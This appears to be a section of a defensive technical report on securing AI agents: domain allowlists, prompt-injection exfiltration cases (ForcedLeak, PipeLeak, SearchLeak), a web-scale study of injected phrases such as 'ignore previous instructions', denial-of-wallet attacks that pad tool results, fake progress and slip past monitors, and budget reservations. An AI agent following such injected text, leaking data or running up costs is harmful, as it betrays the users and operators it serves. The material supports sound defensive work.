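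Salesforce's own instructions can also lead administrators to add a risky entry. *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains how to connect outside sources such as Google Drive, and its sample entry is docs.google.com. That host also serves Google Forms. PromptArmor warns that an attacker can create a form there and have the agent request a URL that contains the stolen data as prefilled answers.

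Redaction covers the agent's replies in the Salesforce web app, but not the tools the agent calls. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes PipeLeak, a flaw that the security firm Capsule Security disclosed in April 2026. The instructions again came in through a public lead form, but this time the agent used an email tool to send the records out. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't check email recipients.

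Capsule found no cap on how much data the agent could send, according to Claw Times. Such a cap would have to count records, not emails. Salesforce responded by requiring a person to confirm email actions by default. According to its *Security Advisories*, the company had already added confirmation to ten actions in August 2025, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, but not to sending email.

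### What a domain name leaves out

An allowlist entry records that somebody once approved a domain name. The program can't determine from the name who wrote the text the agent will read there, or who will receive what the agent sends.

SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Varonis disclosed in June 2026, is an example of the first gap. The attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's own search page, which a domain check would have approved. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the attacker had written instructions into the part of the address that holds the search terms, and Copilot followed them. After one click, Copilot searched the victim's mail, calendar and files. Collab365's *SearchLeak puts Copilot review habits under new pressure* reports that the attack sent the results out through an image request, as in ForcedLeak, and that Microsoft fixed the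 flaw before Varonis disclosed it.

The simplest way for a domain to lose its owner is for its registration to expire. Owners pay for a fixed period, and if they stop paying, the name eventually goes back on sale but stays on any list that includes it. Salesforce sent its browser policy to every visitor, so an attacker could read it and check each domain's registration with a short program in a few seconds.

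Open redirects are links that forward visitors to any page named at the end of the link's address, often so that the site can count clicks. An attacker can name their own page there, with the stolen data attached. This is one reason OpenAI moved from trusted sites to known addresses. The remedy is to stop at each redirect and check the new address as if the agent had proposed it. A network block does this automatically, because the second site needs a new connection. A check on the agent's output, such as Salesforce's redaction, covers only the first address.

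Sites where anyone can publish are harder to deal with because they pose a risk even when they work as intended. GitHub and npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, let anyone with a free account publish. A compromised agent can put private data into a new npm package or a public GitHub project, where anyone, including the attacker, can download it. PromptArmor adds that an attacker can store further instructions on GitHub for the agent to fetch later, so a short injected text can lead to a much longer one.

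An attacker can also collect stolen data without a public page. Many services accept uploads from any program that presents a valid key. If the injected text includes the attacker's own key, the agent uploads the data to the attacker's account on a reputable service. On the network, the connection looks the same as the company's normal use of that service.

Wildcard entries for cloud hosting are unsafe because they cover every customer of the provider, including any attacker who opens an account. A developer who wants the agent to reach one Amazon storage folder might write \*.amazonaws.com because it is quicker than looking up the exact name. PromptArmor lists two similar entries for Microsoft's cloud, \*.blob.core.windows.net and \*.cloudapp.azure.com.

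### Whether reputation predicts hostile text

Trusting only popular, long-established sites does little to prevent leaks, since data can leak through reputable sites such as GitHub, Google Docs and Amazon. It reduces exposure to hostile text only if reputable sites carry less of it.

The best data on how often web pages contain instructions for AI models come from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (full server names such as docs.example.com). They looked for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and reviewed the matches partly by hand to separate real instructions from text that only discusses them.

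They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). The phrases had matched 20,350 pages, so a filter that blocked every match would have blocked more harmless pages, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, than affected ones.

The researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. Slightly over half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and browsers don't display. Most of the rest were in the page's code, often in comments, data meant for search engines, or text in the same colour as the background. Only 236 were visible to a person viewing the page. Another 1,583 were gone when the researchers checked.

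Most of the people who wrote these injections had aims other than theft. The largest group wanted to spoil the output of programs that copy web pages, typically by telling the model to return random numbers. Others forbade reuse of their text or tried to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 injections promoted a product, a site or a job candidate. Only 13, on ten hosts, were written to extract secrets.

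The texts also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages with 100 different injections and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which shows that a passage is hidden. Very roughly, an agent that read random pages as plain text would follow an injected instruction once in three million pages, and the result would usually be a spoiled summary. The models had no tools, so the test didn't measure how often an agent would act on an injection. Attackers also choose their pages, so someone who wants to reach the toner agent will write a review at a toner shop.

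Using a public ranking of domains, the researchers found that injections were rarer among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had raised rates even among some of the highest-ranked sites, while banking and air travel had comparatively low rates. Popularity is therefore a weaker guide to risk for the toner agent, whose job is to visit shops, than the overall pattern suggests.

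Even where the pattern holds, it makes a poor rule for blocking sites, because injections are rare. If unpopular sites had ten times the average rate, about one host in 8,700 would carry an injection, and an agent that blocked them all would lose access to about 8,700 harmless sites for each affected one.

The study also found that on 37% of the affected hosts, the injection came from someone other than the site's owner. It came from users on 81 of the 285 hosts, for instance in a comment, and from contributors, such as people who post job adverts, on another 25. These injections made up only 19% of the total, because a site's operator can put the same line on thousands of pages.

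The larger gap is that nearly all the injections in the ranking are protests, pranks and promotions, and the 13 attempts at theft are too few to compare across ranks. The search also found only known phrases, mostly in English, so it would probably have missed the text that Noma used against Agentforce. Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login. The study therefore supports a link between low popularity and crude injected text, but doesn't show whether reputable sites carry fewer serious attacks.

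Google's study of Common Crawl, which found the 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026, doesn't settle the matter either. Google searched monthly editions of two to three billion pages for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It published the increase without the underlying counts, so the rise could mean a few dozen more pages or several thousand, and it didn't break the results down by domain popularity or reputation. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments by individual site owners, and the archive excludes most social media, where any user can write on a highly reputable domain.

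None of these studies tested the signals that a reputation service would use, such as a domain's age, owner or history of malware, so evidence that reputation predicts attacks on agents is missing. It is still reasonable to use reputation to decide which sites share the smaller request allowance, because a wrong guess affects only a few pages.

### Keeping a list safe to use

An operator can avoid cloud wildcards by listing exact host names, such as the one server the company rents instead of everything under azure.com. Microsoft applies strict matching to a list for help articles in one of its business products. In its example, an entry for www.contoso.com covers every page on that host but not the same pages at contoso.com, so links without the "www" break. Someone has to notice and add the second name, but that is a much smaller problem than admitting every customer of a cloud provider.

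A domain's name stays the same when its owner changes, so software has to check for a new owner. Most registries publish each domain's registration and expiry dates. A daily check can warn when an entry is close to expiring, and can suspend an entry whose registration date is later than the day it was added to the list, since that means the name lapsed and a new buyer registered it. This would probably have caught my-salesforce-cms.com. The check would miss a domain sold privately if it kept its original registration date, as such domains usually do.

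Separate lists for reading and sending address the two things a domain name doesn't show. Salesforce partly separates them by giving each trusted address its own permissions. PromptArmor advises withholding permission to load images unless the agent needs to show images from that site. If docs.google.com is approved but its images are blocked, the agent can still show an employee a link to a document, but an image can't leak data by loading automatically. A leak would require the employee to click the link.

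An agent that opens pages itself needs more than a second list, because the address in each page request can carry data out. The reading list also needs a rule, such as OpenAI's, that the agent can't compose addresses. The sending list should name the specific recipient, such as one code project, form or mailbox, as well as the site. A network block that sees only the domain can't enforce that, so the tool that does the sending should. Anthropic's GitHub proxy, for example, lets the agent upload only to the branch it is working on. The tool can also attach the company's own key to each request and reject any other, so a key planted by an attacker won't work.

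The table shows which measures help against which failure.

| Failure | Exact host names | Ownership check | Short sending list with named recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed registration | No | Yes, except after a sale | Only if the lapsed domain isn't on it |
| Open redirect | No | No | Partly, since fewer sites remain that could forward data |
| Anyone can publish | No | No | Yes for leaks, no for hostile text |
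| Cloud wildcard | Yes | No, since the provider still owns the domain | Yes for leaks, no for hostile text |

If each allowlist entry expires after a set time unless someone renews it and gives a reason, a forgotten domain drops off the list before it can become dangerous. Renewing a short list takes little work. The office with the toner agent, for example, would renew three shops a year. The ready-made lists of 70 or 200 domains that come with coding agents take more work, and the vendor decides which entries stay. Customers can't set expiry dates on those entries, but they can replace the preset with a shorter list.

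## Tool results that inflate an agent's bill

A domain list controls which services an agent may use, but not how much text an approved service returns or how often it prompts the agent to call it again. The agent's operator pays for all of this, so an attacker can run up the bill without stealing anything. Security researchers call this denial of wallet, an attack that harms its victim by making the victim's paid service do costly work.

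### Why an agent pays for old text again

AI companies charge for the tokens going into a model (input) and the tokens it writes (output). The input includes the whole conversation at every step because, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the model's server keeps nothing between calls by default. By the third shop page, the office with the toner agent is paying again for the invoice, the search results and the first two shop pages. Some services can store the conversation so that the program sends only what is new, but this doesn't necessarily lower the bill. OpenAI, for example, still charges for every earlier input token in a stored chain of responses.

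Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T, and the nth P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls this adds up to:

total input = N·P + (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1))·T = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and 100 calls use 5.15 million, so ten times as many calls cost about 79 times as much. The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which also join the history. In a long session, doubling the size of each result roughly doubles the bill, while doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples it. An attacker can therefore raise the bill more by causing extra calls than by lengthening each result.

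At Anthropic's list price for Claude Mythos 5.1, $10 per million input tokens, the 100 calls would cost $51.50. Caching lowers this because the AI company stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the next call repeats it. For this model, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes and 2.5% of the normal price to reread it. If every call finds the earlier text in the cache, the 100 calls cost about $2.52. The number of reread tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls, so caching reduces the repeated charge but doesn't remove it. A hostile tool could also wait six minutes before answering, so that the five-minute cache expires and Anthropic charges to store everything again on the next call.

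### Padding that looks like an ordinary result

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker can exploit this. Their attacker has built or broken into one remote tool that the agent is already allowed to use. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The attacker has no passwords, no access to the victim's computer and no control over the model, and can only write what the tool returns.

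In the paper's example, a user asks for a report on data breaches. The search tool returns a message saying that it has found 200 partial matches and that the agent should continue on page 2. When the agent requests page 2, the tool returns more text and points to page 3, and every page stays in the agent's history. The attack needs no private data, so it could work just as well through a weather lookup.

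A fetched web page also reaches the model as a tool result, so a site's owner could probably do the same with a long series of linked pages, though the researchers tested only tools. Several of their attacks used blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens, well below the 2,500 that Anthropic gives for an average web page, so a single result would rarely look suspicious for its size.

The researchers wrote six versions of the attack and measured what sessions cost at list prices:

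| Attack | What the tool returns | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Padding of constant size and a request for another call | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 of 16 |
| Changing format | Padding that varies in length and layout | $1.07 | $2.99 | 12 of 14 |
| Tool chain | Results that send the agent on to another tool | $0.36 | $1.07 | 2 of 3 |
| Slow start | Small results at first, larger ones later | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 of 19 |
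| Long answers | Requests for lengthy analysis by the model | $0.06 | $0.81 | 1 of 3 |
| Adaptive | Results that grow as long as the agent keeps calling | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 of 14 |
| No attack | Ordinary results | $0.01 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |

Among the 78 sessions on models with a list price, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless one. The researchers capped the length and budget of their live runs, so such an attack could cost more.

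The main experiment, DoW-Bench, had 243 runs on six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Its main measure was the ratio of a session's total input to the input of its first call, and the highest ratio was 14,293. That number exaggerates the harm because each session began with a request of only two to ten tokens. By the formula above, ten calls with 1,000-token results give a ratio of 32.5 if the starting prompt has 2,000 tokens and 4,510 if it has ten. Harmless runs also had high ratios, with medians between 24 and 55 in five of the six families and one run at 209. The dollar figures are a better guide to what a victim would lose.

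Some models ended the session early even with no limit in place. Llama 3.3 stopped within two turns in all nine runs of the direct attack, but the slow-start attack kept the session running and raised the model's average ratio from 23 to 386. Results also varied widely between repeated runs of the same attack on the same model, so an operator can't count on the model to stop.

### Making the model write more

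Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, five times as much for Claude Mythos 5.1. Older attacks increased output by making a model write one very long answer, so the maximum length of a single reply limited the damage. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an attack spread over several tool calls, in which n calls can produce up to n times that maximum.

The malicious tool requires two extra inputs with each call, a step number and a long list of numbers described as a calibration sequence. The model has to write out the whole list, and if it abbreviates, the tool returns an error requesting the complete list. Otherwise, the tool reports progress and requests the next step. After the last step it returns the correct result, so the user has no obvious reason to complain. An automated search refined the wording of the tool's messages.

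The researchers tested six models on 464 requests that each needed one tool. The attacked agents wrote an average of about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as many. At Anthropic's price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.1, that would raise the cost of a request from less than half a cent to $2.86. The smallest increase was 66 times. In 76% to 96% of cases, the attack succeeded and the agent still finished the task correctly. With non-malicious tools, the same agents answered correctly in 84% to 100% of cases.

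The attack also affects operators who run models on their own hardware. It used 100 to 560 times as much energy and cut the speed of other users' tasks on the same machines by about half. These tests all ran in a simulator with placeholder tool results, and tasks that need several tools might go differently. *OverServe* (2026) describes a related attack that makes an agent call its tools more often while it still passes the checks on its task.

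### Why filters miss these results

Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor. The first scores how unusual a text looks to a language model, and the malicious tool's messages scored within the range of honest tool descriptions. The second prompts the agent's own model to decide whether to stop, and the third uses a separate safety model to judge the whole session. The last two often flagged an older attack that plants distracting puzzles, but they flagged this one less than 3% of the time. The researchers explain that the agent's model treated the long lists as a required part of using the tool, and that the safety models check for harmful content, which a list of numbers doesn't contain.

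A filter for prompt injection has a similar problem, because these results never try to change the agent's task. A legitimate search tool could also return "Continue on page 2", and an action reviewer would see another search for the report the user asked for. Filters may still catch cruder versions, such as padding followed by an order to call the tool again, but neither paper tested a dedicated injection filter. A screening model would also have to read the padding, so the operator would pay to process it twice.

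### Four limits before the next model call

Counting works where judging the content doesn't, because every version of the attack has to use tokens, calls or money. Zhang and colleagues propose four limits and test them at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones are:

| Limit | What the program counts | Moderate setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input tokens | 20,000 per call, 50,000 per session |
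| Context growth | Input tokens added since the previous call | 10,000, or three times the first call's input if that is over 2,000 |
| Repeated calls | Tool calls | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 in total |
| Total spend | Cost at list prices | $0.10 per session |

The program around the model checks all four after a tool answers and before the answer goes into the model's next input. The text has used no tokens at that point, but once the program includes it in a request, the AI company charges for it in that call and in every later one. The program is also the only place with all the necessary information. The AI company counts tokens but doesn't know what the task is worth to the user, and the tool's owner may be the attacker.

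The program could avoid the repeated charge by deleting old results, but agents often need them. The toner agent can't compare prices once the cartridge number is deleted. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents 12 tasks that depended on earlier results and ran them with two AI providers. Agents completed two tasks with each provider when the program deleted old results. They completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when it used fixed rules, without calling a model, to replace old results with short lists of facts. On tasks with repetitive results, keeping the full text cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or shortening it. People writing the fixed rules have to know in advance which facts matter, which is easier for a booking system's replies than for arbitrary web pages.

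The researchers first tested the limits on records of 41 earlier attacks. Each of the three settings stopped all 41, which gives the paper's reported 123 successes. This replay made no new model calls, so the recorded attacks couldn't change in response. The researchers then built seven attack sequences with full knowledge of the moderate settings. One sequence added 9,999 tokens per call, one token under the growth limit, and hit the prompt size limit at the third call. None of the seven cost more than $0.105 before a limit stopped it. In 25 live sessions, the limits stopped 23 attacks, and the AI provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

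The growth limit stopped five of the six attack types after they had cost one or two cents. Without it, they cost between 10 and 15 cents before another limit stopped them. An agent can exceed the spending limit, because the limit only blocks calls after the one that crossed it. One recorded attack had cost $0.128 by the time the limit took effect. A program can avoid this by reserving the cost of each call before making it.

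The paper also reports a scan of 3,830 public code repositories for MCP tools. The scan searched for code patterns that suggest any of the four limits, and a manual check of a sample supported the results. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) had such patterns, and none had patterns for all four. The scan covered the tools rather than the programs that run agents, where the researchers say the limits belong. It therefore shows that tool makers rarely restrict their own output, but it gives little evidence of how many agents are protected.

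### Legitimate tasks under the same limits

The growth limit interrupted two of 1,050 test runs on harmless tasks, but those runs were short, at about three turns each. The moderate limit on repeated calls would have stopped all 60 completed runs of longer legitimate tasks, which had 8 to 12 steps, at the sixth turn. It would also block the toner agent's order, which comes on the sixth turn, after the agent searches the mailbox, searches the web and reads three shop pages.

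The researchers replaced the fixed call limit with one that allows more steps as long as the history grows slowly. The new limit still stopped all 41 recorded attacks and no longer interrupted any of the 60 long tasks. The $0.10 spending limit still cut off seven of the long tasks.

The last experiment therefore compared a fixed cap with one that rises as the agent makes progress. It used 24 legitimate tasks, each with ten milestones that the program could check. The fixed cap was $0.10. The other started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten. The researchers switched off the other three limits and ran every task once under each cap, using the model Mistral Small 4.

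| | Fixed cap | Cap that rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The rising cap also allows more spending, and the researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have let just as many tasks finish. The experiment therefore shows mainly that $0.10 was slightly too low for this work. The order of the runs also suggests this. Under the fixed cap, agents completed 4 of 12 tasks when that run came first and 9 of 12 when it came second, probably because the earlier run had left text in the cache and made the second one cheaper. When a cap is this close to the normal cost, a discount can determine whether a task finishes.

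Checking progress before raising the cap can also limit how much a hostile tool wastes, though this experiment couldn't measure that because none of its tasks involved an attack. Under a fixed cap of $0.16, a hostile tool can waste the full $0.16. The rising cap releases the last $0.06 only if the agent is making progress. The difference hardly matters with sums this small, but it would for a task that legitimately needs $50.

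### How a cap lets an attacker stop the work

A cap protects the operator's money by ending the task, which is all some attackers want. For example, the ten-call task from the formula might have a budget of exactly the 65,000 tokens it needs. If an attacker pads only the first tool result with 10,000 extra tokens, about as much text as four average web pages, the model rereads them in each of the nine remaining calls, and the total rises to 155,000. The agent has used 60,000 tokens after the fifth call, and the sixth would bring it to 77,000, so the program stops the task halfway. At $10 per million tokens, the operator has spent 60 cents without getting a result.

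A larger budget only makes this attack more expensive. With a budget of 130,000 tokens, twice what the task needs, the same padding would still stop the agent before its last call. Limiting the size of each result helps much more, because it blocks the padding before the model rereads it nine times. The attacker then has to spread the padding over more results, which makes the growth of the history harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

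Zhou and colleagues tested caps on tokens and on tool calls against their own attack. The caps limited the cost, but the attack still succeeded with most models because the tool adjusted its requests to use as much of the allowed budget as it could. Their tool always delivered the right answer, but one whose owner wanted to stop the work could use up the budget in the same way and deliver nothing.

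Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often tool results inflate an agent's bill and tested a remedy in *Bounded Autonomy*. Their program divides a customer-service task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single token budget, based on what similar subtasks used in normal runs. It holds back part of the total as a reserve that nothing can refill. If a subtask runs out of tokens, the program can start a fresh conversation from verified facts, without the suspect text, and let the agent continue on the reserve.

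Without an attack, agents running Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens with or without these budgets. Three attacks padded several results, made one result extremely long, or returned false timeout errors. Under these attacks, agents with budgets but no reserve completed only 21%, 23% and 31% of tasks, respectively. With the reserve, they completed 58%, 64% and 55%. Most of the reduction in task completion caused by budgets was therefore avoidable, and the agents used less than 40% of the reserve overall.

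How much budgets helped depended on the attack. When one result grew to 512 kilobytes, agents without budgets used 912,800 tokens per task and agents with budgets used about 211,000, with nearly the same success rate. Under the heaviest repeated padding, budgets cut token use by only 22.5%, and agents with budgets completed 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for agents without them. Against false errors, budgets cut token use by just 5%, because the errors were short and the attack returned at most four per task.

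### Faking progress to obtain a larger budget

If a cap rises with progress, an attacker has a reason to fake progress. The tool built by Zhou and colleagues already does this by numbering its steps and reporting after each one that the work is advancing, and the models usually accept these reports. A program that relied on progress reports from the tool or the model would extend the budget when it should stop.

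Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both rule out such reports by having a program check each milestone. In the 24-task experiment, the program had the correct answers in advance, which a real operator wouldn't. Chen and colleagues instead check the business's records, for example whether the order exists in the company's database, and they don't show the agent the conditions it has to meet. This works only if the attacker can't alter those records, which Chen and colleagues assume.

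For the toner agent, the program could confirm that the invoice is in the mailbox and that the payment service has recorded an order. It would be harder to confirm that the agent has compared prices, because the only evidence is on the shops' own pages. If the program counted every new shop page as progress, a hostile site could increase the agent's budget by serving more and more pages. Research tasks have this problem throughout, because nobody has a list of correct findings to check against.

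A fixed maximum allowance limits what an attacker can gain by faking progress. In the 24-task experiment, an attacker who faked every milestone would have gained six cents. Operators can therefore use progress to decide when to release the rest of a set allowance, but shouldn't let progress raise the allowance without limit.

An attacker's tool may also return correct results wrapped in padding, so that the agent reaches every milestone but uses more tokens than it should. A check on milestones will release the money each time because the work is done. Budgets for each subtask handle this better, because they compare the tokens used with what the same step normally needs. Chen and colleagues needed records of normal runs for each type of task and each model to set these budgets. A company that handles thousands of similar refund requests can collect such records, but an office that sends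 its agent to a different set of websites every week can't.

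## Runaway agent loops and budgets reserved before each call

An agent can run up a large bill even without an attacker. If a tool keeps failing, the model may retry it hundreds of times, and the operator pays for every attempt until something stops the agent.

### Overruns that nobody intended

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cost overruns that users of 21 agent projects reported on GitHub between 2023 and April 2026. It adds 47 related entries, such as developers admitting that their software had no budget setting, and sorts all 110 by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries. In another 22, the software hid or miscounted the cost, and in 13 the conversation kept growing, which made each call more expensive than the last. Another 12 involved software with no working budget limit, and 11 involved agents that passed parts of a task to other agents, which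 then spent money at the same time. These counts are rough because a second person who sorted the entries independently often chose a different cause.

The largest loss in the collection was about $2,150, reported by one user. Another user spent $235 in four days because Claude Code got stuck shortening its conversation history, which it does when the text gets too long. A cap on the number of calls wouldn't catch every case, since a monitoring component in one project sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no overrun that anyone had prevented before a user paid for it.

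Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026), a consultancy survey, found that 97% of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, a figure that includes trivial overruns. In 36% of organisations, a runaway session had materially affected the budget or operations, and only 32% had software that automatically stops an agent stuck in a loop.

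The best-known story of a runaway agent is poorly documented. In November 2025, the outlet Tech Startups repeated a Medium post about two agents that asked each other for clarification for 11 days and cost $47,000. Anhaia retells it in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* and lists the missing safeguards: a cap on model calls, a money budget for each conversation, a check for repeated requests, and a log where a person could spot the loop. Both Anhaia and ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. These add up to $25,658, and neither account explains the other $21,000 or how an 11-day loop could produce four weeks of rising costs. ZenML points out that the original post promoted its company's own product for running agents.

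### Why alerts and monthly caps act too late

A prepaid balance normally works as a spending cap because the agent stops when the money runs out, but automatic top-ups remove that cap. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes a Codex agent that kept reviewing the same data on a home computer while its owner, a technology journalist, was travelling with a poor connection. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day, for a total of just under $500. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports a similar loss on an account that automatically refilled $1,000 at a time.

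An alert only helps if somebody sees it and can act. Software can enforce a cap without anyone watching, but many caps rely on delayed spending figures. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says its project caps lag by about ten minutes and users pay for any excess in that time. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a similar cap for cloud customers that covers one service in one project and resets every month. When spending passes the cap, Google blocks new requests but finishes those already in progress and charges for them. If someone lifts the cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount.

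The delay can be much longer. In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user reported setting an €8 cap and trying a new research model, which returned an error and showed no charge. Four days later, Google emailed to say the account was €138 over. The billing page showed more than 26 million input tokens, and the user concluded that the failed task had run on Google's servers for 92 hours. This is one customer's account, though others in the thread described similar tasks that never ended.

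A monthly cap is also too coarse to protect a single task. If the office with the toner agent allows $200 a month, one loop on the first day can spend it all, leaving the agent unable to work until the next month. Microsoft adds that most gateways count spending by API key, but one agent run may use several keys and providers, so the gateway can't link the calls. Microsoft's own system, TokenOps, gives every run an identifier and counts all its calls against one budget.

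The people and agents that a cap restricts must also be unable to change it. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that a developer at the firm OX Security used up a month's budget for the coding tool Cursor in hours. The developer then found that an ordinary user could raise the company's limit to over $1 million without the administrator being told.

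### How two calls can both pass the same check

Counting money immediately after each call is faster than waiting for a bill, but it still fails when several calls run at once. Suppose an agent has a budget of $1.00 and has spent $0.70. It wants to read two shop pages in parallel, with one model call for each. At Claude Mythos 5.1's prices, a call with 5,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens costs no more than:

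5,000 × $0.00001 + 4,000 × $0.00005 = $0.05 + $0.20 = $0.25

Each call turns out to write 3,000 tokens, so each costs $0.20.

| Moment | Program checks the balance only | Program reserves the maximum first |
|---|---|---|
| Call A asks to start | $0.30 left, allowed | $0.30 left, allowed, $0.25 set aside |
| Call B asks to start | $0.30 still showing, allowed | $0.05 left, refused |
| Calls finish | $0.40 charged | $0.20 charged, unused $0.05 returned |
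| Total spent | $1.10 | $0.90 |

On the left, each check is correct when the program makes it, but the total exceeds the budget because the program checks each call before the other has been charged. With m calls in progress, the overrun can reach m − 1 times the maximum cost of a call, so 20 parallel calls could exceed this $1.00 budget by $4.75. On the right, the program treats money that a call might use as already spent. It has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible operation, or two calls could still be checked against the same balance.

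Khan reproduced this error with three agents sharing a cap of 0.06 cents, where each agent's call cost 0.023 cents. Without reservations, all three agents passed the check and together spent 0.069 cents in every one of 30 trials. When the program locked the balance and reserved 0.031 cents for each call, only one agent could start, and spending never exceeded the cap. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error happens but not how often it occurs in practice.

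The lock works only if the programmer remembers to write it. Khan therefore built a budget tool in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to spend the same budget twice. For a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates did as well.

In another test, five existing tools each exceeded a two-cent cap in all 30 of their runs, and Khan's never did. Three of them limited the number of steps, which is a poor substitute for limiting spending because one step can cost far more than another. The other two tracked spending, but only after each call returned.

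Separate counters cause the same kind of overrun. In an early test of TokenOps, a research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget but kept separate counts, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. Microsoft moved the count to one shared ledger. By default, each agent checks a local copy and updates the ledger after the call. This is faster, but parallel calls can pass the check using an outdated total. A stricter setting reads the ledger before every call.

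### What a reservation costs and where it fails

Reserving the maximum ties up money that calls never use. In Khan's trial with the lock, two calls cost 0.046 cents together, which was under the cap, but the program refused the second because together they might have exceeded it. Having the second call wait for the first to finish would have solved this but taken longer. Khan's default method estimates the input from the length of the text and reserves about six times the real cost on average, though the median is 2.5 times. Asking the AI company for an exact token count brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to every call.

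The maximum reserved for a call must also include any hidden text that will be billed. Some models generate reasoning text that is billed but never shown to the user, which Khan puts at 5 to 50 times the visible answer. The ordinary limit on output length doesn't always cover this text, so the developer must set a separate limit on reasoning.

After each call, the program relies on the AI company's usage report to return the unused part of the reservation. Khan cites bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures and simulated 1,000 sessions in which the company underreported use. When it reported half the true use, 666 sessions exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by 138% on average. Comparing the count with the real bill after every three calls cut the average overshoot to about 23%, but few operators could do that. Google Cloud, for example, usually takes up to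 a day to publish actual costs.

### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* by Chen and colleagues, the proposal that held back part of each task's budget for recovery, combines reservations with separate allowances for each step. A trusted program called the host controls the task, and all model and tool calls pass through its gateway. For a customer who wants to return a kettle, it might work like this:

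1. The host fixes the steps before the agent starts: find the order, check that it qualifies, record the return. It also sets which tools each step may use. The agent can plan freely within a step but can't add one.
2. The host gives the first step a token allowance. It does this only once per step, so retrying, restarting or renaming the agent brings no new tokens.
3. Before each model call, the gateway reserves the input tokens plus the largest permitted answer. Afterwards it records the actual use and returns the rest to the step's allowance.
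4. When the agent finishes the step, the host checks the company's records. If they confirm the result, the host opens the next step and passes on a short list of facts instead of the whole conversation. Padding from one step therefore doesn't add to the cost of the next.
5. If a step runs out of tokens or repeats itself without progress, the host freezes it. It may then restart the step with tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the task's total. The whole task gets at most three such attempts, and nothing refills the pool.

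The host also has to check whether the original call succeeded before it retries. If the tool that records the return timed out, the return may or may not exist. The host looks it up and doesn't repeat the call if the lookup is inconclusive, which prevents duplicate refunds or orders.

The gateway can keep the total under the cap because every token is always in exactly one account:

total budget = spent + reserved for calls in progress + unspent in steps + not yet assigned + recovery pool

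Calls move tokens between these accounts but never create any. Calls by helper models also count, so a filter that uses a model to review actions would draw on the same budget.

A step's allowance has to be larger than the number of tokens the step will use. Before each call, it must cover the tokens already used plus the reservation for that call, which is the input plus the largest permitted answer. Suppose that answer is 16,000 tokens, as it was for one of the models in the tests. The first call has 2,000 input tokens and writes 500, and the second has 4,000 and writes 500. The step uses 7,000 tokens, but before the second call it needs an allowance of 2,500 + 20,000 = 22,500. A hostile tool can waste some of the difference before the gateway refuses a call.

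Chen and colleagues set allowances from recordings of normal tasks. They take the highest requirement in each task, find a level that covers 95% of tasks, and raise it using tasks left out of the calculation. Every step in the same kind of work starts from this figure, so an easy step gets as much as a hard one.

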